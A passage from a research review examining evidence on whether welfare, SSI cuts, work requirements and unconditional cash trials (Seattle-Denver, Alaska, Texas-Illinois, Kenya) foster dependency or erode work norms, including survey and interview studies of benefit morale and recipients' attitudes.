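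Young people who lost SSI replaced only a third of the lost benefits with higher earnings. Those who stayed off SSI earned about $4,400 a year on average and were about $76,000 worse off over the next 16 years. Deshpande (2015), in *Essays on the Effects of Disability Insurance*, an earlier version of this research, adds that even the 10% whose earnings rose most barely recovered what they had lost. Their incomes also became much less steady, because low-paid jobs often have irregular hours and end suddenly.

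Some did find lasting work. In the earlier version, losing SSI made a young person 11 percentage points more likely to earn at least $15,000 in a year, about what a full-time minimum-wage job pays. Later work with the same design found an increase of about 4 points, from 10 to 14 percent. The estimates seem to differ because their comparison groups differ. The larger one compares young people who lost SSI with those who stayed on it, almost none of whom earned that much, while the smaller one compares them with a group in which many left SSI later.

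After losing SSI, the average young person's earnings hardly grew, even though the late 1990s were a good time to look for work. If SSI had mainly been holding them back, their earnings should have risen as they gained experience. But SSI may still have done some harm. Deshpande notes that low expectations and poor incentives during childhood may have damaged their schooling and health before they turned 18, and removing the benefit at that point would not undo the damage.

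Parents responded very differently when a younger child lost SSI. Officials reviewed nearly all the children due for a medical check at the end of the 2004 budget year, but only 40 percent of those due at the start of the next. Deshpande used this sudden drop in reviews to measure the effect on families, and found that parents replaced the whole benefit by earning more. Some had evidently been working less because of the payment, or using it to spend more time with a disabled child.

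| Who lost support | Share of the lost benefit replaced by higher earnings |
|---|---|
| American parents whose younger child lost SSI | All of it |
| Dutch parents whose disability insurance was cut | About 60% |
| Young Americans who lost SSI at 18 | About a third |
| Michigan single mothers who lost TANF | Less than a tenth |

The Michigan figure is a rough comparison of the rise in average earnings with a full year's benefit. The first two groups were mostly adults who could do a good deal of work. The other two had weaker prospects, one because of disability and little schooling and the other because of very little recent work. Whether a cut leads to self-support seems to depend largely on whom it affects.

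A cut can also harm people who were not its target. When an 18-year-old lost SSI, younger siblings went on to earn about $3,100 a year less as adults, perhaps because the family had less money while they were growing up. Their parents did not earn more to replace the lost SSI income.

### Crime as a substitute for the benefit

In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (2022), Deshpande and Mueller-Smith linked the young people in the SSI study to two decades of criminal records. Losing SSI at 18 raised the average number of criminal charges from 2.04 to 2.50. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution, rose by 60 percent, while other charges rose by about 10 percent. The chance of being in jail or prison in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 percent overall, and from 0.7 to 2.4 percent for women.

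Removal from the benefit made the young people 4.4 percentage points more likely to hold a steady job and 9.3 points more likely to be charged with a money-making offence. These were largely separate groups, as almost nobody with a steady job had several such charges. Many got by without the benefit through crime rather than the work that supporters of welfare cuts hope for.

The effect on crime lasted longer than the loss of income that caused it. In the first five years, the young people who lost SSI after a review were 45 percentage points less likely to be receiving it than they would otherwise have been. About a decade later the difference was only 14 points, mainly because many people in the comparison group had also left the programme, but the effect on money-making crime had grown from 3.6 to 5.7 points. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith suggest that it grew because a criminal record made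 it harder to find a job, and because the recession of 2007 to 2009 drew some people who had previously worked into crime.

Removing a young person from SSI saved the government about $49,000 over two decades, counting SSI, medical care and extra tax revenue. Higher spending on police, courts and prisons offset about $41,000 of that, and the estimated cost to victims was another $85,600. These results concern disabled young people from very poor families, who already had high rates of arrest, so they are a poor guide to how a mother of two would respond to losing TANF. The design is strong, though, because young people born a few weeks apart should not otherwise differ much.

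### Work requirements

In 2008 Britain began requiring single parents of children aged 10 to 16 to look for work in order to receive support, which had previously been unconditional. Broadway and colleagues report that the change made single parents 10 percentage points more likely to move into work, but also 18 points more likely either to go on disability benefits or to be jobless without any benefit. In principle, work requirements should move people who can work into jobs without affecting anyone else, because only those who don't comply lose support.

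Broadway and colleagues also describe a cut in Australia, where single mothers with little work history became more likely to return to a former partner soon after their payments fell. A woman who returns because she can't pay the rent now depends on her partner instead of the state.

Harsher penalties may reduce employment. *Penalties in the Safety Net* examines a reform that made families lose TANF for longer after breaking a work requirement. Far fewer families returned to the programme, and formal employment fell because people took longer to find jobs. This may be because they had also lost the programme's help with job search and childcare. Penalties also led whole households, including members who still qualified, to drop out of food assistance and Medicaid health insurance. In Michigan, Al-Chanati and Husted found that many families earned more after a penalty than before it. But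 some people may have been penalised for appointments they missed because they had just found a job.

American states have also tried work requirements outside cash welfare. In 2018 Arkansas told Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month. About 18,000 people lost their coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found in *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019) that employment had not risen. More than 95 percent of the people affected already met the requirement or should have been exempt, so the policy could have moved few people into work.

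*Employed in a SNAP?* (Colin Gray and colleagues, 2023) used Virginia's records to study the work requirement for food assistance, comparing adults just below the age at which it ended with those just above. The requirement cut participation by 53 percent among those subject to it and had no detectable effect on employment. Homeless people were especially likely to lose their benefits.

In July 2025 Congress extended work requirements in both Medicaid and food assistance. Most adults aged 19 to 64 who have Medicaid through its expansion to people with somewhat higher incomes will have to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, unless they are ill or have a child aged 13 or under. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. States have until 1 January 2027 to introduce the Medicaid requirement, so its national effects cannot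 yet be measured. The law also extended the food-assistance requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. To learn whether the new rules make people more self-reliant, researchers will have to match benefit records to earnings, as they did in Virginia, and find out how people without earnings are living.

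## Experiments with unconditional cash

Welfare gives people money and then takes some of it back when they earn. If recipients work less, either the payment or its withdrawal could be the reason. Cash experiments help separate the two, because some let people keep more of their benefit as they earn and others pay the same amount whatever people earn. If being provided for makes people dependent, these payments should too.

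An experiment would show dependency only if recipients, besides working fewer hours, came to value work less, gave up looking for it, or were unable to do it when the payments stopped. A fall in hours alone would not be enough, since anyone who comes into money can afford more free time.

### A guaranteed income for poor families

Under a negative income tax, the government guarantees a certain income to a family that earns nothing, and gradually reduces the payment as the family's earnings rise. From 1968, governments tested the idea in four American trials and one Canadian one, comparing families offered the guarantee with similar families who could claim only ordinary welfare. Some trials were small. The one in rural Iowa and North Carolina began with 809 people, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024).

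The trial in Seattle and Denver had 4,800 families, more than the other American trials combined. According to Price and Song's *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2017), the trial guaranteed a family of four between $17,600 and $25,900 a year in 2013 prices, for three or five years. The family lost between 50 and 80 cents of this for each dollar it earned. With a guarantee of $22,200 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, a family that earned $10,000 lost $5,000 of the guarantee and ended up with $27,200.

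Adults offered the income guarantee worked about 12 percent fewer hours while it lasted, mostly because they spent longer out of work. They earned about $1,600 less a year. Their families' after-tax income rose by only about $640 a year, or $2,000 after a correction for unreported earnings, so they took much of the benefit as time away from work.

A lottery also set each family's withdrawal rate, and families with higher rates did not work noticeably less than those with lower ones. This suggests that the guarantee mattered more than the withdrawal rate, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

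Most reviews have concluded that the five trials reduced work moderately or not at all. Riddell and Riddell (2025) reach a different conclusion for two-parent families in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*. They found that random assignment had apparently failed in Seattle and in Gary, Indiana, where the treatment and control groups differed before the payments began. In Denver, New Jersey and Manitoba, the guarantee made mothers 17 to 26 percent less likely to work and cut their hours by 21 to 36 percent. Fathers worked 6 to 10 percent less in Denver, Manitoba and the Pennsylvania part of the New Jersey trial.

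The older estimates were lower partly because the original New Jersey analysis left out about half the families. In Manitoba the government closed the trial in 1978 without paying for any analysis, and many records stayed on paper in an archive. Riddell and Riddell digitised those records, which increased the number of couples in the data by 65 percent, to 821.

In these records, women in Manitoba who were offered the guarantee also reported being happier, taking part in more social activities and being 27 percent more satisfied with how the couple divided the housework. Their answers do not fit learned helplessness. Many of the women seem to have exchanged paid work for work at home, as mothers in the 1970s often did when they could afford to.

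In 1984, Murray cited the Seattle-Denver trial as evidence that welfare breaks up families, because early results showed more couples separating. A 1986 conference volume, *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, found no reliable support for a large effect. Riddell and Riddell trace the result entirely to Seattle, where random assignment had failed.

### Mothers who were already on welfare

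A guaranteed income gives a working couple a reason to work less, but it may encourage a mother on welfare to work more if it lets her keep more of what she earns. Riddell and Riddell (2021), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, tested this by separating single mothers who had been on welfare before the lottery from those who had been working.

In Denver, single mothers who had been working cut their hours by about 10 percent, while those who had been on welfare increased theirs by about 35 percent. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so earlier researchers who looked at all single mothers together missed them. In Manitoba, single mothers offered the guarantee became about 14 percentage points more likely to have a job and worked about 210 more hours a year, an increase of about a third.

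Manitoba's ordinary welfare fell by roughly a dollar for each dollar a mother earned above $20 a month. The guarantee fell more slowly, and it paid more than welfare to a mother who did no work. If generous support had kept these women at home, they should have worked even less under the guarantee. They worked more, which is good evidence that welfare's steep withdrawal rate had discouraged them from working, and that time on welfare had not destroyed their willingness to work. The evidence comes from fairly small groups of women, who knew the guarantees would end.

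The Manitoba trial also included the town of Dauphin, where every low-income family could receive the guarantee. Dauphin could have shown whether attitudes to work change when a whole community has support to fall back on. But the town's families were not assigned by lottery, and nobody has digitised its survey records.

### Seattle and Denver, forty years later

Price and Song traced many of the Seattle and Denver families in Social Security Administration records. The surviving data contained no names, so they matched families by the pattern of the children's birthdays. The method worked only for families with at least two children, and identified 45 percent of the parents and 59 percent of the children in those families.

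In the two years after the guarantee ended, parents who had been offered it for three years worked and earned about as much as the control group. Most studies would have ended by then and found no lasting effect. Over the following decades, however, parents who had been offered the guarantee earned about $1,800 (7 percent) less per year than the control group and were 3.3 percentage points less likely to work in a given year. The losses were largest between the ages of 50 and 60. These parents were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, but not reliably more likely to receive them, so probably more of them wanted to stop working, but their health was no worse.

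For each extra dollar that parents received from the government, they earned about $2.40 less after the trial, even with later earnings discounted at 3 percent a year. Because the lost earnings exceeded the extra money, the drop does not fit well with the explanation that families saved some of the money and used it to retire early. Hourly wages did not fall in the first two years after the payments, which counts against a simple loss of skills.

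The parents may instead have ended up in worse occupations. Price and Song's online appendix (2025) shows that those on the three-year guarantee later held jobs that required less reasoning, mathematics and language, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. Such a job might pay as well at 35 but be harder to keep, or less worth keeping, at 55. Price and Song's 2018 version describes the later losses only as "possibly driven by occupational changes".

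This is the best evidence from any cash trial that support can do lasting damage to people's working lives. It deserves some caution, because the researchers could follow only about half the parents and the Seattle lottery looks unsound. The estimates for Denver alone are similar but less precise. The control families could also claim ordinary welfare, so the trial compared generous support with less generous support. Even so, the delay suggests that trials with short follow-ups could miss such damage, including the Canadian earnings supplement trial, where researchers stopped tracking people less than two years after the last payment.

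On average, the effects did not reach the next generation. As adults, the 5,658 children in the follow-up earned about the same whether or not their parents had been offered the guarantee, and were about as likely to claim disability benefits. The margin of error excludes a fall in earnings of more than $1,500 a year or a rise of more than $820, so it also excludes gains as large as those of the sons of mothers' pension recipients. Those mothers may have been in greater need, and they had no food stamps or AFDC to turn to.

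The result is weaker evidence on the effect of receiving welfare. Many control families also received benefits, and the trial raised the share of families receiving any benefits by only 22 percentage points. After adjusting for this, Price and Song can rule out only that parents' receipt increased their children's disability applications by more than 56 percent.

Children whose parents had the five-year guarantee were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to work in a given year, and 3.5 points more likely to receive disability benefits, than those whose parents had the three-year one. Price and Song ran many such comparisons, and some would look important by chance. But if the differences are real, a programme that lasted throughout childhood could have larger effects than any of these trials did.

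### Payments to everyone in Alaska

Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. Residents receive the full dividend however much they earn. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) puts the dividend at around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for an average household.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people employed. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

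Some Alaskans probably worked less, since more worked part-time. But they also spent the money, which created jobs. Jones and Marinescu found that employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in those that sell outside the state, which is consistent with an effect from local spending.

Alaska's dividend is useful evidence because it is permanent and goes to everyone, so any effect on the whole society's habits has had time to appear. Employment has not fallen in four decades, which is evidence against the idea that any unearned income erodes the work norm. But nobody can live on $2,000 a year, so the dividend is hardly a test of what happens when people no longer need a wage.

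### Casino money and Cherokee children

In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, opened a casino and began sharing the profits among all its members. Each adult received roughly $4,000 a year, whether or not they worked. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee and colleagues, 2010) compared Cherokee children who were still young when the payments began with older Cherokee children and with non-Native neighbours.

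Parents did not detectably work less. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made them 22 percent less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17. Akee and colleagues think better parenting was a likely reason.

The tribe also kept each child's share of the profits in trust and released it sooner to those who finished high school, so some of the extra schooling may be a response to that reward. Either way, these children grew up with income their families had not worked for, and they did not become less able to look after themselves.

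### A thousand dollars a month

The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, beginning around the start of the pandemic. The payments did not shrink when recipients earned more. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues report the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026).

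The payments made recipients 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and reduced their work by one to two hours a week. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Partners and other adults in the household cut back by about as much. For every dollar the programme paid out, household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents.

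Supporters of unconditional cash often hope that people will use the time to train, start a business or wait for a better job. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of jobs and no clear increase in new businesses or degrees, though the results for education looked somewhat better among younger people. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They said they were happier in the first year, but not in the second or third.

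These results deserve more weight than those of most trials because 96 percent of participants answered the final survey and the researchers could check employers' records. The fall in work seems larger in those records than in the survey answers, so trials that rely on surveys alone may underestimate it. The effects on income and hours grew over the three years.

But the fall in income and hours was moderate, at 5 or 6 percent. Most people did not treat $1,000 a month as a reason to stop working. Spells without a job lengthened by only about three and a half weeks, from an average of nearly eight months.

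### Smaller and more targeted trials

Researchers in Germany paid €1,200 a month for three years to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and already earned between €1,100 and €2,600 a month (CTV News, *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income*). The payments did not reduce any existing benefits. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 107 recipients studied did not withdraw from work and had better mental health.

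This result contradicts the American one less than it seems to. If the payments had lowered employment by 4 percentage points, as in Texas and Illinois, only about four of the 107 would have stopped working, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. The participants also had jobs and no one else's income at home to live on, so they are not the people critics of welfare worry about.

Baby's First Years gave 1,000 low-income American mothers monthly cash from the birth of a child, with some receiving $333 and the rest $20. The organisers planned to make the payments for 40 months but extended them to 76, according to ACF, the children and families office of the US health department. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Maternal Employment*, Sauval, Duncan and colleagues (2024) found no detectable overall difference in paid work between the two groups of mothers over the first four years.

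The larger gift does not seem to have helped the children either. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) quotes the researchers as finding "consistent null results" for the children's development after four years. That makes the Cherokee findings look less general, though these children are still too young to show whether the money will affect their schooling or earnings.

American cities and charities have run many other pilots. A review from AEI, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), counts at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised trials with published results on employment, and on average the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the thirty had at least 500 recipients. A small trial can easily miss a fall of a few points or show a rise by chance, so the average is not strong evidence that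 cash increases work.

*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, argues that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes. Without a control group, such a rise is weak evidence that cash helped, since many people who enter a programme during a bad year would have found work anyway.

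### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer experiment in 295 villages in rural Kenya. It randomly assigned 44 of them to receive payments for twelve years, according to J-PAL, a research network that supports randomised trials. Every adult in those villages gets about 75 US cents a day. In 80 other villages the payments lasted two years, and in another group each recipient got $500 at once. A hundred villages received nothing.

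Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal Basic Income* that, after two years, people in the villages that received monthly payments worked as much overall as people in the villages that received nothing, but worked less for wages and more for themselves. They opened more businesses, mostly outside farming, and earned more from them.

A Kenyan who wants to open a shop may be unable to borrow the money for stock, so a cash payment can make her labour more productive. A recipient in Dallas is less likely to face this problem. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that long-term trials in poor countries often find lasting gains in earnings, work or education, some of them more than ten years after the payments. GiveDirectly raises money for such payments and so has an interest in favourable findings, but the Kenyan results are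 consistent with its account. For people this poor, cash can relieve a poverty trap, and there is little sign that it creates a new one.

### Why the results differ

| Payment | Amount for each recipient | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 4.1 points fewer in the labour market |
| Germany | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No detectable change |
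| Baby's First Years | $333 a month | 76 months | No detectable change in four years |
| Alaska | About $2,000 a year | Permanent | Same employment, more part-time work |
| Kenya, long-term payments | About $22.50 a month | 12 years | Same total work after two years, more self-employment |

Payment size explains only part of the pattern. Alaska's dividend is about a sixth of what people in Texas and Illinois received, but Germany's payments were large too.

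What the money replaces also matters. The German recipients kept their existing benefits, and Illinois passed a law to protect most of its recipients' benefits, so in both places the payment came largely on top of other support. In Texas only Medicaid and energy assistance were protected, so recipients could lose other benefits, such as food assistance. The organisers in Illinois and Texas turned away people who received SSI or disability insurance or lived in subsidised housing, because they had the most to lose. In the 1970s experiments, families had to choose each month between the guarantee and welfare, and for mothers on welfare, choosing the guarantee meant keeping more of their pay. A government that replaced other benefits with a basic income could produce either response, depending on whose benefits it abolished.

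When only a few people in a city receive money, their spending has no noticeable effect on the local economy. In Alaska and the Kenyan villages, everybody received it, and the extra demand may have created jobs. Trials with scattered recipients could therefore exaggerate how far a universal payment would reduce employment. But oil revenue funded Alaska's dividend, and foreign donors funded the Kenyan payments. A country that taxed its own workers to fund the payments would take spending out of the economy as well as putting it in.

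The length of the guarantee should also matter, since someone who knows that payments will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job. In Seattle and Denver, families with a five-year guarantee generally reduced their work more than those with a three-year one. Halfway through the experiment, officials told about 150 Denver families that their payments would last twenty years, but these families behaved much like the others. They may not have believed the promise, and the payments did end early.

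### Working less or losing the will to work

The Seattle-Denver trial was one of the few to examine whether people had lost the will to work, rather than whether they worked less. Interviewers asked fathers six questions about work and mothers ten, including whether the head of a household has a moral obligation to work full-time. The answers were almost the same with and without the guarantee. The only clear difference was that men offered the guarantee were slightly more likely to agree that a man who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect. With sixteen questions, one such difference could be chance. Interviewers questioned the men about nine months into the trial on average, which is too early to show a slow change.

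In Texas and Illinois too, any change in recipients' attitudes to work went against the critics' argument. Sarah Miller, one of the trial's economists, reports on a page called *New Research* some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society. They were also more likely than the control group to have applied for a job recently, which suggests that they had not given up on work, though they applied for fewer jobs.

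The studies of Alaska's dividend, the German payments and the mothers in Baby's First Years mainly provide evidence on employment. Their results make a large loss of motivation unlikely, since it would probably have led some people to leave work, but a smaller change in attitudes could have gone unnoticed. There is even less evidence on ability. Parents in the Seattle and Denver trial later held less demanding jobs, which may be a sign of lost skills, and no other trial has followed adults in a rich country for long enough to check.

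Nearly all the trials were also limited because recipients lived among neighbours, friends and relatives who worked and expected them to do the same. In the tipping-point model described earlier, a work norm holds as long as most people follow it, so paying a few thousand scattered people for three years could not show whether the norm would collapse if everyone received enough to live on. Kenya's twelve-year payments go to whole villages and will run until about 2030, but at $22.50 a month they are below the extreme poverty line, and recipients still have to work.

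## Surveys and interviews on work norms and self-reliance

Few of the cash trials asked people what they thought about work, so most of the evidence on whether welfare erodes the work norm comes from opinion surveys and long interviews. These deal directly with the attitudes that worry critics of welfare, but people may not tell an interviewer the truth or act on what they say.

### How wrong is it to cheat?

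The World Values Survey and its European counterpart ask people in dozens of countries whether claiming government benefits without being entitled to them can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Economists call reluctance to make such claims "benefit morale" and often reverse the scale so that 10 is the strictest answer. Benefit morale is only a proxy for the work norm, since someone who would never cheat may be content to live on benefits she is entitled to.

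Heinemann (2008), in *Is the Welfare State Self‐Destructive?*, found that long-run growth in benefits and unemployment was associated with lower benefit morale. Halla, Lackner and Schneider (2009) repeated that analysis in *An Empirical Analysis of the Dynamics of the Welfare State* and found that neither link was reliable once they allowed for lasting differences between countries.

Halla and colleagues then built their own model, using answers from 30,582 people in 18 rich countries between 1990 and 2000. When a country's social spending rose by 1 percent of national income, benefit morale rose by 0.03 points at first but was 0.22 points lower ten years later. A one-point rise in unemployment raised benefit morale by 0.06 points at first and lowered it by 0.09 ten years later. They conclude that the welfare state destroys its own foundation. The delay fits Lindbeck's idea that old habits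 hold for a while after incentives change.

The evidence is too thin for that. The method compares each country with itself at other dates, so the nine countries surveyed only once can't help estimate the effect of spending. Six separate effects of spending and unemployment are therefore estimated from just 22 surveys in the other nine countries. Average benefit morale also changed little in those nine, by no more than a quarter of a point between the first survey and the last, and it rose in Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and Ireland. The spending figures include pensions and health care, so they can go up because a population is ageing.

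Comparisons between countries don't support the theory either. Denmark, where social spending is high, had the strictest average of the 18, at 9.6, and Greece had the most lenient, at 7.2. This doesn't refute the theory, because generous benefits may be easier to run in countries where people are honest. Halla and colleagues cite the economists Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc, who found that countries with high benefit morale tend to protect workers with unemployment benefits, while others tend to protect them by making dismissal difficult.

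Unemployed people were about 0.4 points more lenient than employed people with similar incomes and schooling. Living on benefits may have changed their views, but lenient people may also lose jobs more often, or people may excuse whatever they are most tempted to do. Halla and colleagues give roughly this last explanation for a similar gap between poor and rich households.

### Age, period and generation

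Lindbeck expected norms to weaken as new generations grew up with generous benefits. Heinemann did find that people born later were more lenient, but such a difference between generations is hard to establish.

Suppose that in 2000 people aged 30 are more lenient than people aged 60. They may be lenient because they are young, in which case they will become stricter, or because they belong to a more lenient cohort, meaning people born at about the same time. Interviewing them again in 2030 doesn't settle it, because thirty years of general change in public opinion will have affected them too. The trouble is that

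birth year + age = survey year

Now suppose that strictness depends on all three:

strictness = a × age + c × birth year + p × survey year

Adding any number to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every prediction unchanged, so more data can't separate the three trends without an extra assumption.

Heinemann left out general change over time, which assumes that it had no effect. When Halla and colleagues included it, the difference between generations disappeared. In their own data, they sorted people into five-year birth groups, which breaks the exact link between age, birth year and survey year, and again found no difference between generations. People became stricter by about 0.03 points with each year of age.

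But grouping people this way also assumes that everyone born within the same five years is alike. The survey answers would fit almost equally well if age made no difference, each later birth year was 0.03 points more lenient, and society as a whole was becoming stricter by an extra 0.03 points a year. So the analysis by Halla and colleagues removes the evidence that younger generations are morally laxer, but it doesn't rule out that they are.

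The same difficulty applies to *Increasing Demands on the Welfare State?* (Ljunge, 2011), which reports that younger generations in many countries are more relaxed about claiming benefits. However, *A Bedrock of Support?* (Svallfors, 2011) found that Swedish attitudes to the welfare state, including suspicion that others abuse it, were largely stable from 1981 to 2010.

### Sick leave in Sweden

Swedes' behavior changed much more than their stated views. Ljunge (2012), in *The Spirit of the Welfare State?*, used official records on about 160,000 people to study sick leave between 1974 and 1990. The insurance paid 90 percent of lost earnings up to a cap, and for the first week of an illness workers decided for themselves whether they were fit to work. Sick pay is insurance for people with jobs rather than welfare, but it relies on similar restraint from claimants.

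The rules for sickness insurance hardly changed until 1988, when it began to cover the first day of an illness. Yet the share of workers who claimed it for at least one day in the year rose from 54 percent in 1974 to 69 percent in 1990. People born in 1919 claimed it in 45 percent of the years they worked, compared with almost 80 percent for people born in 1960. Worse health is an unlikely explanation, because people were living longer and had fewer heart problems.

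After adjusting for age, income, schooling and children, Ljunge found that people were about 1 percentage point more likely to claim for each year later they were born. This estimate assumes that claiming followed no general trend over time. Allowing for a trend lowers the estimate to 0.6 points, but requires assuming that age makes no difference. The records would also fit a general rise in claiming of about a point a year, combined with a tendency for people to claim less as they age.

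Swedes claimed benefits more and more under nearly constant rules, as the theory of weakening norms predicts. They may also have been slowly learning how easy it was to claim them.

Ljunge also tested whether workers followed the example of people two to four years older in the same county, with similar jobs and schooling. When the share of that older group claiming was 10 percentage points higher, a worker was 4.7 points more likely to claim three years later. An influence of that size would account for 40 to 50 percent of the rise between generations. But when Ljunge followed the same workers over time, the estimate fell to 1.2 points.

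A third method used death rates in the older group to pick out changes in its sick leave caused by bad health, and gave an estimate of about 7 or 8 points. All the estimates are positive, but they differ so much that it is hard to say how strong the influence was. Ljunge accepts that the influence could work through information as well as stigma.

This is the best evidence in this literature that people's restraint in claiming benefits can weaken over time. It falls well short of showing welfare dependency, because everyone studied had earnings, and a worker who stays home once a year with a doubtful cold can still support herself.

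### Do attitudes lead people on to welfare?

Critics sometimes say that recipients have less confidence or a weaker commitment to work than other people. Where this is true, the difference may have existed before they claimed. Plotnick, Klawitter and Edwards (1998), in *Do Attitudes and Personality Characteristics Affect Socioeconomic Outcomes?*, tested this with a national survey that questioned 2,153 American girls aged 14 to 16, almost none of whom had been on welfare in their own right, and followed them into their late twenties. About 15 percent received AFDC by age 25.

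The survey measured commitment to work by asking which of seven jobs, such as washing dishes or cleaning, the girls would take at $2.50 an hour, which was below the minimum wage. Those who later went on welfare were willing to take slightly more jobs (3.3 on average, against 2.8). Plotnick and colleagues think this was because these girls expected to earn little, not because they had a stronger work ethic. Even so, the result doesn't fit the view that recipients start out unwilling to do menial work.

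The future recipients also had slightly lower self-esteem (30.8, compared with 31.6 for the others, on a scale from 10 to 40) and were a little less averse to accepting welfare. These differences mostly stopped predicting welfare use after adjustments for family background, including childhood poverty, the mother's schooling and who had brought the girl up. A sense of control over one's life did not predict welfare use either. Disliking school did predict it, except among black women.

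Some of the measures were poor. The questions about control had a reliability of only 0.22, where 1 is perfect, and the survey measured aversion to welfare with two questions. Poor measurement makes a trait look less important than it is. Attitudes at 15 may also have changed by 22. Still, the differences were small even before adjustment, so better questions would probably not reveal a large effect.

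Causation could also run the other way, with welfare lowering self-esteem. Plotnick and colleagues describe a careful 1996 study by Marta Elliott, which found that white women in the same survey who had spent more years on welfare had lower self-esteem in 1987, even after adjusting for their self-esteem in 1980. Using a different survey, Ann Nichols-Casebolt had found that going on AFDC reduced psychological well-being among black recipients but not reliably among white ones.

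Both results fit learned helplessness. But women often go on welfare just after divorcing or losing a job, which could itself lower their self-esteem, and neither study could fully separate the effect of welfare from that of the events that led to it.

### How work changed recipients' beliefs

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project made a better test possible by offering an earnings supplement to randomly chosen single parents on welfare. Before the trial, 32 percent of the parents without a job agreed that they could do little to change many of the important things in their lives, compared with 22 percent of those with a job. The gap may exist because work makes people more hopeful or because hopeful people are more likely to find work.

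Gottschalk (2005), in *Can Work Alter Welfare Recipients' Beliefs?*, used the lottery to separate the effect of work on beliefs from the effect of beliefs on work. Hopeful parents were no more likely than others to receive the offer, but parents who received it worked more. In effect, Gottschalk divided the offer's effect on beliefs by its effect on hours worked, much as the Norwegian study of judges did with awards. This method is valid only if the offer changed beliefs solely by getting parents into work.

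In the trial, 4,958 parents responded to four statements at the start and again three years later. The table shows the increase that work and the offer itself each produced in the share of parents who rejected a statement more firmly the second time. The last column multiplies the effect of work by the roughly 100 extra hours that Gottschalk attributes to the offer.

| Statement | Effect of 1,000 extra hours of work, in points | Effect of the offer, in points |
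|---|---|---|
| There is little I can do to change important things in my life | 21.5 | about 2 |
| I have little control over what happens to me | 8.1 | about 1 |
| I sometimes feel pushed around | 16.7 | about 2 |
| I am often angry that people like me never get a fair chance | 37.3 | about 4 |

The last column is safer to rely on. The offer led parents to work in 2.6 more months over the three years, which is hard to reconcile with only 100 extra hours. If the hours figure is too low, the first column is too high.

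The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Gottschalk ran eight tests, separating people who came to reject each statement more firmly from people who came to accept it more. Five results were statistically significant by a lenient standard that looks for an effect only in the expected direction. Only two, one about anger and one about feeling pushed around, were significant by the usual standard.

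Gottschalk also concludes that work changed beliefs only among people under 30. On an index of control from 3 to 12, the estimated effect of 1,000 hours of work was 1.6 points for this group and 0.5 for older parents. But both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The supplement could also have changed beliefs directly, rather than through work. A mother may feel less pushed around simply because she can suddenly pay her bills. Everyone who had qualified for the supplement could still receive it at the three-year interview, so the result doesn't show whether the new beliefs lasted after the money stopped.

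Even with these doubts, the result suggests that some recipients had been too pessimistic about their chances and that experience could correct this. Gottschalk notes that welfare may have made them pessimistic, or pessimists may be more likely to go on it. We can't tell which from the trial, because everyone in it was already a long-term recipient.

### What recipients say and do

For *Making Ends Meet* (1997), the sociologist Kathryn Edin and the anthropologist Laura Lein interviewed 379 low-income single mothers in four American cities, including 214 who lived mainly on welfare. Edin and Lein found many of them through people the mothers already trusted, and went over each family's budget until its income roughly matched its spending. Benefits covered about three-fifths of what the welfare families spent. Nearly half the welfare mothers made up part of the difference by working, mostly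 in jobs they hid from the welfare office. Many also had help from relatives, boyfriends or their children's fathers.

These parents hid their work because the welfare office would have taken back most of what they earned. By the standard of the values surveys they were cheating, but they were also working to support their children. Benefit morale and the work norm can therefore move in opposite directions, and greater tolerance of cheating in a survey doesn't necessarily mean less willingness to work.

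Halla and colleagues cite a 1986 study that put fraud in AFDC and food stamps at 2 to 4 percent. Edin and Lein's sample was not random, so their figure can't be applied to the whole country, but the contrast between the two figures suggests that mothers told them things they would not have told an official. Earnings records therefore make some recipients look more dependent than they were.

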